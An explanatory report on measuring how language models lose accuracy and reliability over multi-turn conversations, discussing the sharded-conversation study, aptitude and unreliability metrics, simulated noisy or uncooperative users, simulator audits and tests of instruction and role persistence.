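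In **CONCAT**, the model receives all the shards at once as a bulleted list, with a request to take every point into account. Success here rules out damage from the cutting and rewording. If the rewording had lost the rate of melting, for example, the model would fail on CONCAT too. A model that succeeds on both controls but fails in the sharded conversation has trouble with receiving the information piece by piece.

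CONCAT scores averaged 95% of FULL scores. The verification step had already removed every task on which the list scored below 80% of the original, so this average does not show that splitting up a task is generally harmless. But the comparison uses only the tasks that remained, and for those the rewording explains little of the loss.

The controls also don't separate several causes. In a sharded conversation, unlike in CONCAT, the model lacks information at first, there are more turns, and the context contains the model's own earlier replies. Only further experiments can separate the effects of these differences. The simulator also rewords each shard as it goes, while CONCAT uses the prepared wording, but this difference is smaller and the audit is reassuring about it.

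### Results on the models of 2025

The main experiment used about 600 instructions, 15 models and three conditions, with ten runs of each combination. That makes up to 270,000 conversations, and the researchers report running more than 200,000, costing around $5,000. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and included two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

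The table shows the published scores averaged across the models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The summary task was too long for two models, so its row averages the other 13.

| Task | What the model has to produce | FULL | CONCAT | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | A database query in the language SQL | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | Commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
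| Math | The answer to a word problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The first four tasks are pass/fail, and the other two have graded scores. The caption score measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference caption, so a score of 36 does not mean that 36% of the captions were correct. A good caption may score low because it uses different words.

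Every model did worse in the sharded conversation than on FULL on every task it attempted, except Cohere's Command A, whose caption score rose from 27.7 to 27.9. The 39% is a relative loss. Laban and colleagues divided each model's sharded score by its FULL score on each task and averaged the ratios with equal weight, so a fall from 90 to 55 counts the same as a fall from 18 to 11.

The losses varied considerably by task and by model. Scores on database queries fell most, by 52 points, 7 of them from the rewording alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 78 to 66 on Code, but from 95 to 33 on Actions. An average over all six tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will do on a particular kind of work.

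A high score on single messages did not prevent a large drop in long conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its FULL score on average and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%, although Gemini's FULL score was far higher. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not do noticeably better, keeping 64% and 61%.

Decline here means that the replies are worse than those in a short control, not necessarily that they worsened from one turn to the next.

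### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

An average does not reveal whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones from run to run. The ten runs per instruction allow Laban and colleagues to distinguish the two. For scores S₁ to S₁₀ on one instruction, they calculate three numbers:

average score = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) ÷ 10

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the ten scores

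unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

**Aptitude** is how well the model performs on a good run, and **unreliability** is the gap between its performance on good and bad runs. The researchers calculate both for each instruction, then average across instructions.

With only ten scores, a percentile usually falls between two of them. The common solution is to interpolate linearly between those two scores. The 10th percentile is then nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest, and the 90th is one tenth of the way from the second highest to the highest.

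Suppose a model passes an instruction in nine of ten runs, with a pass scored 100 and a failure 0. The lowest score is 0 and the second lowest is 100, so the 10th percentile is 90 by linear interpolation. The two highest scores are both 100, so the 90th percentile is 100. Aptitude is therefore 100, and unreliability, the difference between the two percentiles, is 10.

Now suppose that it passes six times in ten. The two lowest scores are both 0, so the 10th percentile is 0. The two highest are still 100. Aptitude is again 100, but unreliability has jumped from 10 to 100. The same calculation gives every possible result for a pass/fail task:

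| Passes in ten runs | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can go from eight passes to two without any change in aptitude or unreliability. A drop from nine passes to two raises unreliability but leaves aptitude unchanged. So on pass/fail tasks, a lower chance of success will normally show up as unreliability rather than lost aptitude, until the model hardly ever succeeds.

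The effect remains after averaging over many instructions. A model might have a 90% chance of passing any task in a single message and a 60% chance in a conversation, with nothing else different. With ten runs of each task in each setting, its expected aptitude stays within a fraction of a point of 100, while its expected unreliability rises from about 30 to 96. The model has only become less likely to succeed, but someone who saw just these two numbers might conclude that it had kept its ability and become erratic.

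Aptitude fell by 16% between FULL and the sharded conversation, while unreliability rose by 112%, from roughly 24 points to 50. Laban and colleagues conclude that the drop in performance is due mainly to unreliability and much less to a loss of aptitude. For the four pass/fail tasks, that result is partly a consequence of how the two measures are calculated. Graded scores can separate aptitude from unreliability more cleanly, but the published averages combine all six tasks.

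Aptitude would have fallen much further if the models had become completely unable to do certain tasks. Most of the instructions that a model could solve in a single message must therefore still have been solvable in some of the conversations. This makes starting again more promising for a user whose chat has gone wrong than it would be if the model failed the same way every time.

The paper illustrates the difference with a model whose average score on ten instructions falls from 90 to 60. If the model solves six of them every time and the other four never, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, aptitude and unreliability are both 90. If it always solves three, solves five in six runs out of ten, and never solves the other two, the paper reports an unreliability of 60, but its own definition gives 50.

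For pass/fail tasks, it helps to also report how many instructions the model solved in all ten runs, in only some, and in none. These counts require no extra runs and directly show what the two percentiles can hide.

Stronger models were more consistent with single messages, but this advantage largely disappeared in conversation, where all 15 models had an unreliability between 44 and 63. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 on FULL to 71 in the sharded conversation, while its unreliability rose from 13 to 50. Llama 3.1 8B was already erratic with single messages, and its aptitude fell from 65 to 59 while its unreliability rose from 49 to 56.

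### How many pieces it takes

Revealing one fact per turn is an extreme way to talk, and the loss might disappear if the user gave more information at a time. To test this, the researchers took 31 instructions that had exactly eight shards, regrouped the content of each into one to eight pieces, and ran every version with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Splitting the task into just two pieces made both models less reliable. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 when it received everything at once, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 32, 45 and 56. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. This fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's results showed no clear trend beyond three pieces, while GPT-4o became even less reliable as the number of pieces grew.

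The two-piece result also comes from unusually demanding tasks. These instructions had eight shards, while a typical instruction in the main experiment had three to five, so each half contained a good deal of information. The researchers acknowledge this and expect a more gradual loss on simpler tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that every request spread over two messages is at risk.

Splitting a task does no harm if the pieces can stand alone. In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document into English, receiving two more sentences at each turn. Neither did worse than when it received the whole document in one message, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher, 40.9 compared with 35.9. The models could translate each new pair of sentences without changing their earlier work, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the entire answer to the snowball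 problem.

The researchers suggest that splitting a task across messages is likely to hurt performance if the model has to write something new, the instruction is complex enough for three or more shards, and each new shard requires a change to the whole solution. This is a hypothesis drawn from seven tasks. It is useful when choosing test material, because a model may score well on a long conversation of independent questions without having to combine information from different messages.

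### Newer models

Most of the models the paper tested were out of date by the time it won an award at ICLR in April 2026. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that the award committee discussed this and considered the method and conclusions still relevant to state-of-the-art models. The committee's judgement can't replace new measurements, but two sets of newer results exist.

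In early 2026 Laban and his team reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a news report based on a post on X, puts the loss at 33%, down from 39%. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

The improvement may be smaller than the change from 39% to 33% suggests. The Decoder describes the 33% loss as relative to CONCAT, while the original 39% was relative to FULL. CONCAT scores were about 5% lower than FULL scores, so the original loss relative to CONCAT was roughly 36%. Either way, the newer models had removed only a small part of the loss.

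*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) made another comparison, testing five models on 627 instructions from the same six tasks. Two of the models are much newer than those in the original study. The table gives the difference between FULL and sharded scores in points out of 100, with each task weighted equally.

| Model | Points lost in the sharded conversation |
|---|---|
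| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

As in the older results, the best model on single messages was not the most robust. Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less. All five models had relatively large losses on Actions and Database, and moderate losses of similar size on Captions. Losses on Code and Math varied widely between models.

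In the 2025 results, summaries lost 8 points, fewer than any other task. This small drop may be weak evidence that models handle summaries well, because a score that starts low has few points to lose, and those 8 points were more than a third of the FULL score.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the 39% and 33% to measure progress, because Li and colleagues report losses in points and the earlier figures are relative losses. Their sharded scores averaged about 55, so the average relative loss was roughly a quarter.

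Even after the conversion, part of the difference comes from the test rather than the models. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, lost about 28 points on average in Laban and colleagues' study and 19 in Li and colleagues' later one. Li and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and limited each reply to 1,000 tokens. They also scored only the final reply, which should have lowered the sharded scores, if anything, because an earlier correct answer no longer counted.

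Nine points is more than the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-4o in the later study, so showing progress requires running the old and new models under identical conditions. Li and colleagues' table meets that condition, and in it GPT-5.6 Luna loses less than GPT-4o. However, their results cannot be divided into aptitude and unreliability because they ran only one conversation per instruction and model. Neither rerun covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

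### Is the simulated user too artificial?

Few people explain a problem one fact at a time. In the 2025 version of the paper, Laban and colleagues concede that this "can seem unrealistic and adversarial". They also cite an analysis of public chat logs in which slight and severe gaps in users' instructions were equally common, but their own test mainly represents severe ones. The experiment with two to eight pieces partly answers this objection by showing that the effect does not depend on one fact per turn, at least for complicated tasks.

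The simulated user's passivity is a more serious problem. When the model answers that Jay needs three hours, the simulated user usually just adds another fact. A real user might object that the answer ignores the melting snowballs, and a programmer might run the faulty function and paste the error message into the chat. Either response would show the model that its answer was wrong, and often why. The simulator rarely produced such corrections, so the test may leave out help that models would get in practice.

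Laban and colleagues argue that their test still understates real losses. The simulated user states the goal in the first message, stays on topic, doesn't misunderstand the model and never gives up in frustration. By the last turn it has supplied everything the model needs, which real people often fail to do. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which people asked to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time. The scoring rule is also generous because it credits the best of several answers.

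These are good reasons to think that some real conversations are harder than the simulated ones. It is still unclear whether the simulations overstate or understate the difficulty of real conversations overall, because the researchers did not measure how much models gain from a user's objections or lose from a user's omissions. Omissions also require a different comparison. If the user never mentions the melting, no model can be expected to find the answer, so the fair control is a single message with the same fact missing.

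According to The Decoder's report on the 2026 rerun, Laban suspects that users who change their minds would cause steeper drops. The original shards cannot test this because they never contradict each other. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, published in July 2026, introduces a framework that turns single-message tasks into conversations in which the user also revises the request. The tester has to redefine the correct answer after every revision. If Jay decides at turn 4 that 36 snowballs are enough, the correct answer becomes three hours, which was wrong a moment earlier.

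The choice of tasks also limits the results. All six are in English and text only, and have answers that a program can score. Laban and colleagues leave open whether the same loss occurs in creative writing or other open-ended work. They describe their experiment as a controlled stress test, so a 39% loss does not mean that 39% of people's long chats go wrong. The percentages are best used to compare models or repairs under equal conditions.

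## Adding noise and simulating difficult users

The simulated user in a sharded conversation stays on topic, spells correctly and never takes anything back. Real sessions are messier, so a tester has to add some noise while still knowing the right answer. Not every kind of noise allows this. Random choices in the flight task, for example, destroy evidence about the user, so even an ideal learner does worse. If the noise preserves the evidence, a lower score is more likely to come from a weakness in the model.

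### Adding noise without losing the answer

The safest method is to start with a clean conversation that has a known answer and make a noisy copy of it. For the Lisbon trip, the copies might look like this:

| What to add | What to hold fixed | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant remark about a neighbour's car alarm | All the relevant messages and the final request | The plan gets worse, or "quiet street" appears among her requirements |
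| Three turns about cooking salt cod, then "back to the hotels" | The facts before the digression and the request after it | The model starts the plan afresh or drops the budget |
| Typing errors | Names, numbers, dates and words like "not" | The model misreads a message that a person can still understand |
| A changed or withdrawn requirement | All the other requirements, and the turn at which the change applies | The old requirement comes back, or others disappear with it |
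| Vague answers | The facts, which the user supplies when asked | The model guesses when it should ask |
| Impatience | The facts and their order | The model apologises at length or skips a necessary check |

In the clean copy, an on-topic message of equal length takes the place of each distraction.

Irrelevant remarks added as noise should be true, because false ones can make answers less factual than true ones do. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) kept the final question fixed and changed only the turn before it, which was correct but unrelated, wrong and unrelated, or wrong and related. Answers became less factual from each condition to the next.

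Simulated typing errors need to be checked by hand, because a random edit can change a message's meaning. It might turn "not" into "now" or a budget of 120 into 20, and the model would then be right to answer differently. A simple check is to ask someone who hasn't seen the original what the garbled message means, and to drop the message from the test if they can't recover the original meaning.

When a user changes their mind, the correct answer also changes. *DynaRev* (2026), a test for agents that use websites, requires each revision to identify the old requirement and its replacement and to make clear which one applies. *When Context Changes* (2026) tests a model on booking a venue, a caterer and a shuttle while the requirements change. Each scenario has one answer that is currently best and at least two others that were best earlier, so the tester can tell an outdated choice from an ordinary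 mistake.

A model can keep following a withdrawn requirement even in a short session. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model did this when it wrote code, and did it much more often when it had more requirements to track. The problem appeared as soon as the user withdrew the requirement. If the steep streets return at turn 30, the tester should try the same withdrawal in a short conversation before blaming the session's length.

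Even careful construction leaves errors. Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 580 generated tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* by hand and had to correct 101 of them.

### What distractions cost

Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant text makes models worse at solving problems, and newer experiments extend this to conversations. *MT-OSC* added one or two turns to sharded conversations and averaged the results over six models and four tasks. Turns that were related to the topic but irrelevant to the task lowered performance by about 7.9%. Repeated turns and fillers like "Um" lowered it by 2.5 to 3%. All three additions made the conversation longer, so the larger drop from the irrelevant turns probably comes mainly from their content.

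*MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is a much longer test. It turns the play-by-play records of 120 basketball and ice hockey games into conversations averaging 33 turns. The model receives each game in pieces, keeps track of the score and answers questions. Some questions, such as who scored 12 minutes and 17 seconds after a particular basket, depend on events in different parts of the game.

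Each of the four tasks uses 30 games. In the task-switching games, the user interrupts with three unrelated maths problems per period and asks three questions about the match. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models, all from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Following instructions | Finding earlier events | Reasoning over events | Switching tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 87 | 71 | 67 | 72 |
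| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 43 | 72 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| o1 | 53 | 64 | 63 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 56 | 67 | 50 | 41 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 49 | 40 | 39 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 31 | 37 | 36 | 36 |

The task-switching column shows how well models did in conversations with interruptions, but not how much the interruptions lowered their scores, because the other columns come from different games and questions. To measure that drop, a tester would run the same match questions again with on-topic messages in place of the maths.

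Models also varied in how well they found earlier events as the game went on. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55% at 8 turns to 13% at 32, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 88% to 82%. Most models did worse when the record was split over 20 turns than when they received it all in one. But most did better with the split record when the task was to report the current score. Splitting a record can help if each piece needs only a simple update.

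Other tests add noise to the work of **agents**, models that act through software tools, for example by changing a booking. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made simulated customers ambiguous, contradictory, long-winded or prone to drift off the subject. With these customers, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 73% to 65%, while o3's fell only from 70% to 68%. These losses are closer to a worst case than to a typical one, because the researchers tuned the noise to harm a strong reference model as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Faulty output from the tools did more damage, cutting GPT-5.2's success rate to 61%.

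### Users who digress, lose patience or break off

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a cooperative simulated user with four difficult ones. The tasks were 89 travel and restaurant bookings from the MultiWOZ collection and 157 customer-service cases from **τ-bench**, in which an agent works for an airline or an online shop. Five models attempted each task four times with each user. An attempt succeeded only if the final database matched the correct one exactly.

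To keep the tasks solvable, the researchers split the user's goal into pieces of information and used a program to track which ones the user had conveyed. If the user tried to leave early, the program made sure they gave the remaining pieces first. If a message broke off, the program marked the lost facts as not yet conveyed. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to check every conversation and reran any that had missing information.

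The losses below are relative to the cooperative user, averaged over the five models and both sets of tasks.

| The user's behaviour | Average loss | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brings up unrelated subjects and complains if ignored | 29% | The agent never makes the booking |
| Sends very short or unfinished messages | 18% | The agent invents settings for its tools |
| Asks for services the agent cannot provide | 12% | The agent keeps rereading its tool instructions |
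| Gets angry about failures and delays | 11% | The agent spends its steps on apologies |

The averages don't show how much the effect varied between models. With the digressing user, GPT-4.1 Mini's success rate on MultiWOZ fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%, but the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano's fell from 23.6% to 9.8%.

The agent had 30 steps of reasoning and action per conversation, and small talk used up some of them. Shim and colleagues checked that 30 steps were normally enough, but Nano ran out far more often with the digressing user. A tester should count these cases separately from wrong bookings. The amount of noise depends on the agent, since a weak agent fails more often and so faces an angrier user. This is realistic, but for a strict comparison between models it is better to script the same outbursts at the same turns.

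### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users make these experiments affordable but also introduce error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

The simulators were generally too polite, too wordy and too informative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers up front, while a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators,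 up to 77.8%.

Difficult users are hard to simulate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one simulator, GPT-5 Mini, using what they had learned about people. Some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Shim and colleagues also tried simulating difficult behaviour just by describing it in the prompt. When this simulated user both digressed and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1 Mini still succeeded in 87.6% of the MultiWOZ bookings, compared with 76.1% when the full system controlled the user.

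The choice of simulator can change a result as much as the noise does. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, the customers are anxious, angry or otherwise emotional, and may give up before the agent has finished. When GLM-5.2 played the customer, GLM-5.3 was the best agent, completing 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts. When Qwen3-235B played the customer, GLM-5.3 completed 31.7%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 32.2%. The gap may arise because one simulated customer gives up sooner than the other, or because GLM-5.3 works better with a model from its own family.

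Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller effect on τ-bench's shopping tasks, where GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% depending on the simulator. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results were also further from the second group's results than from the first's.

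An average can hide this kind of mismatch. Suppose people succeed on 30% of hard tasks and 50% of easy ones, while simulated users succeed on 10% and 70%. With equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, both averages are 40%, although the simulator is off by 20 points at each level. Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared success rates at each difficulty level. American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts.

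Part of that gap may be regression to the mean. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and a model that failed a task in all five will often do slightly better on it in new runs, whoever plays the customer. A safer method is to sort the tasks with one set of simulated runs and compare the results from human customers with a fresh set.

### Auditing a simulator

An audit has to cover both what the simulated user says and what happens to the agent as a result. A practical order is:

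1. **Check the facts.** Read a sample of clean and noisy conversations and mark whether the user conveyed every necessary fact. If the noisy user leaves out more, the test has confused noise with missing information.
2. **Compare the behaviour with people's.** Useful measures are message length, facts per message, politeness, and how the user reacts to an error.
3. **Try a blind test.** Give judges a real and a simulated conversation and ask which is real. In *TRACER* (2026), they picked out general-purpose models in over 98% of cases. They identified the human conversation only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, when the other came from a small model trained to imitate users.
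4. **Compare the outcomes.** Have people complete some of the tasks, including easy and hard ones, and check whether the models still rank in the same order.
5. **Change the simulator.** Run the main comparison again with a model from another family.

The blind test is not enough by itself, because a simulated user can sound human and still reveal too much information. The comparison should also use people whose conversations the tester did not use to improve the simulator.

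People's judgements can also reveal faults in the scoring. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures.

### Short or long, clean or noisy

To separate the effects of length and noise, the tester needs four versions of each task: short and clean, short and noisy, long and clean, and long and noisy.

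The short version might have eight turns. Six give the Lisbon user's requirements, and the other two are either neutral or distracting. The long version adds 24 on-topic turns that contain no new information. The distracting turns should be the same distance from the final request in both versions.

All the scores in this table are invented. Models A and B do equally well in short conversations.

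| Version | Clean | Noisy | Cost of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, both models | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Long, model A | 75 | 69 | 6 |
| Long, model B | 75 | 52 | 23 |

Model A has two separate losses. Length costs it 15 points and noise costs it 6, whether the conversation is short or long. Together they explain the fall from 90 to 69. In model B, noise hurts more in a long session, which statisticians call an **interaction**:

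interaction = (long clean − long noisy) − (short clean − short noisy)

For model A this is 6 − 6 = 0, and for model B it is 23 − 6 = 17. The difference matters for repairs because removing the noise from a long session improves model A by only 6 points, but model B by 23.

Shim and colleagues' results include real examples of both patterns, but for two kinds of noise rather than noise and length. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1 Mini lost 3.4 points when the user digressed and 3.4 when the user asked for unavailable services. With both, it scored 86.0, almost exactly the score expected from adding the two losses. Incomplete messages alone lowered its score by 4.5 points, so the expected score with both digressions and incomplete messages was 84.8. The actual score was 76.1, an interaction of 8.7 points.

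The tester also has to decide how much noise to add to the long version. Using two distracting turns in both versions tests whether the same distraction does more harm in a long session. Keeping the share at a quarter instead gives the long version eight distracting turns. That may be more realistic, but a larger loss could then come from the extra noise alone.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. In the short version, noise reduces the odds of success from 9:1 to 5.25:1, a factor of 0.58. The same factor would reduce a score of 75 in the long version to about 64, which is an interaction of 5 points on the score scale but no interaction on the odds scale. Model B's score of 52 shows an interaction on either scale. Because the scales can disagree, it is best to choose one before seeing the results.

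Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data because the estimate combines the errors of four scores. With 200 independent pass/fail conversations per version, the 95% margin of error for model B's interaction is about 11 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,000 conversations per version. Using the same tasks in all four versions usually helps, but ten runs of one task provide less information than one run each of ten different tasks.

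### Published measurements of the interaction

A few studies have measured how noise and length combine, but none runs the full design in an ordinary chat with a leading model of late 2026. The closest, *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026), tested three small models on 999 yes/no questions, either alone or at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained neutral confirmations, talk about the question's subject, talk about invented things, or talk that pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

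Longer conversations were often harmless or even helpful. Only Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with length, and only when the conversation was misleading. It also answered "I don't know" less often, so it appeared more confident when it was wrong. Phi-4-mini improved with length in all four conditions.

The paper does not directly test for an interaction, meaning whether the effect of length differs between the neutral and misleading conditions. In all three models, its estimates show accuracy rising more with length after neutral confirmations than after misleading talk. This is consistent with an interaction, but the misleading talk combines noise with deliberate pressure, so noise alone may not explain the difference.

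The clearest figures for current-generation systems come from document editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) had models repeatedly edit a document and undo the edit, and measured how much of the original survived. After two interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 with irrelevant files in its context and 94.7 without them. After 20 interactions, it scored 71.5 with the files and 77.8 without them. The gap grew by 5.9 points, from 0.4 to 6.3, and it also grew for the three other models in the comparison.

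But every edit was a separate request, so the model never read a growing chat. The irrelevant files had twenty chances to cause an error instead of two, and errors stayed in the document. So the total damage can grow even if the model is no more distractible at the twentieth edit than at the second.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied noise and length in question answering over documents, again without a conversation. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, making 10% of the distracting passages hard lowered the score by 6 points at 4,000 tokens and 26.5 points at 128,000 when the rest were easy distractors. When the rest were random Wikipedia passages, the drops were 6.5 and 4 points. In that case, the score at 128,000 tokens had already fallen to 30.5 without any hard distractors, so it had much less room to fall further.

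## Testing what should stay fixed: instructions, role and correct answers

A model in a long session has to change its replies when the user supplies new information and hold firm when nothing relevant has changed. At turn 20, the Lisbon user might send any of these messages:

| Message | What should change | What should stay |
|---|---|---|
| "We can go up to 150 euros a night now." | The hotel budget | The rest of the plan |
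| "Tell me all about the history of Alfama." (At turn 1 she asked for five sentences at most.) | The subject | The five-sentence limit |
| "Which of these hotels did you like best when you stayed there?" | Nothing | The role of a travel assistant that has never stayed anywhere |
| "I don't think that museum shuts on Mondays." | Nothing, unless she turns out to be right | The opening hours |

The user sets her own budget, so the model should accept the new figure. She may be mistaken about the museum, so the model should weigh her doubt against the other information it has.

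If the user in a test is always right, a model that yields to everything scores 100%. If she is always wrong, a model that never yields scores 100%. A fair test needs both kinds of message, and a simple way to combine the results is

discrimination = share of correct suggestions accepted − share of wrong suggestions accepted

The score is the percentage of correct suggestions a model accepts minus the percentage of wrong ones it accepts, so a model that accepts every suggestion and one that accepts none both score 0. A model that accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 20% of wrong ones scores 70 points, as does one that accepts 75% and 5%. The second model rejects more correct suggestions but accepts fewer wrong ones, so testers should publish both rates as well as the difference.

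### Instructions that should outlast a change of subject

In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) tested nine models on three tasks. For each task, GPT-5 wrote about 100 single-message requests and about 100 longer conversations.

In the instruction task, the user begins with "From now on, always answer in at most 5 sentences", chats about other subjects, and then asks a question that invites a long answer, such as one about the whole history of the Byzantine Empire. In the tool task, the user jumps between subjects and the model has to pick the right tool, such as a weather service or a calculator, for each request. In the booking task, the model has to give the final date, time and party size after the user changes her mind, makes small talk or mentions a friend's reservation.

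The table shows the percentage correct in the single message and then in the conversation.

| Model | Sentence limit | Choice of tool | Final booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92 → 33 | 100 → 98 | 92 → 79 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |
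| Qwen3 8B | 83 → 27 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 88 |
| Average of all nine | 80 → 39 | 100 → 77 | 98 → 86 |

Most of these models were better at updating a booking than at keeping to a rule, partly because a date and a time are easy to copy, while a question about an entire empire tends to produce too long an answer. But the single-message version had the same difficulty, so that difficulty cannot explain the fall from 80% to 39%.

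Conversation length doesn't explain much of it either. Across the models, 40% of replies kept to the limit in conversations of 5 turns, 38% at 7 turns, 15% at 8 and 25% at 11. Most of the loss was therefore already present in 5-turn conversations, and there was no steady decline in longer ones. Each figure comes from a small number of dialogues, so the fluctuations mean little. (Myung writes that instruction following peaked at 96% at ten turns, but the paper's tables list that figure under tool selection.) The single-message version puts the limit next to the question, whereas in the conversation other subjects and replies come between them. The experiment can't separate these influences, or show whether the instruction gets less attention as text accumulates.

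GPT-4o lost less than GPT-4o-mini, which fits Myung's further conclusion that larger models lose less, but on the tool task Qwen3 32B lost 53 points and Qwen3 8B only 11. Accuracy on this task varied more clearly with the number of tools, falling from 98% in conversations with two tools to 64% in conversations with five.

One published example is a warning to anyone who builds such tests, because two entries in its answer key were probably swapped. A user asks for a table at 7 pm, mentions that her friend Sarah booked for 6 pm, and then raises the party from three to four. The paper lists 7 pm as the model's error and 6 pm as the correct answer. If the scoring program had used these entries as printed, it would have marked a correct reply wrong.

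Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* is a broader test of realistic conversations. It covers four skills: following earlier instructions, using what the user said earlier, staying consistent with the model's own replies, and editing a text through several versions. For each conversation, a person wrote a yes/no question about the final reply, and a language model answers it.

Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, describe a March 2026 revision that reworded or tightened about 54 ambiguous tasks and made Gemini 2.5 Pro the grader, which raised agreement with human ratings by more than 5 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 65.7%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 63.4% and GPT-5 at 63.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1, the best open-weight model named, scored 46.1%. Newer models have since come out. Scores from before the revision are not directly comparable with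 these. Gemini 3 Pro's narrow lead should also be read with some caution, because the grader was another Gemini model.

The differences between skills are more useful to a tester than the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro reached 82% on using earlier information, but no model got above 57.5% on editing, where the average was about 38.5%. Editing may be so hard because it combines both demands in one reply. If the Lisbon user asks for a different restaurant on Thursday, the model has to change one line and leave the other six days alone. Gupta and Siegel report no single-message control, so their scores measure how often models fail in conversations but not how often the conversation causes the failure.

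### Scoring drift from a role

**Drift** is a gradual departure from an instruction or role set at the start of the session. Testers can check a sentence limit by counting, but a role is harder to check, so they usually ask the same questions at several points in the session and measure how far the answers have moved from the first ones.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, give a simple version. (This is Guy Laban, who did not work on the sharded conversations.) They had one language model play a client with an invented life and another play an adviser, and they asked the client about its worries, emotions and motives before the conversation and again at intervals. A separate program turned each answer into an **embedding**, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The drift score at turn t is

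drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(answer at turn t))

where E is the embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between two of them. If the first answer were the point (1, 0) and the later one (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the drift 0.2. Identical answers have a drift of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

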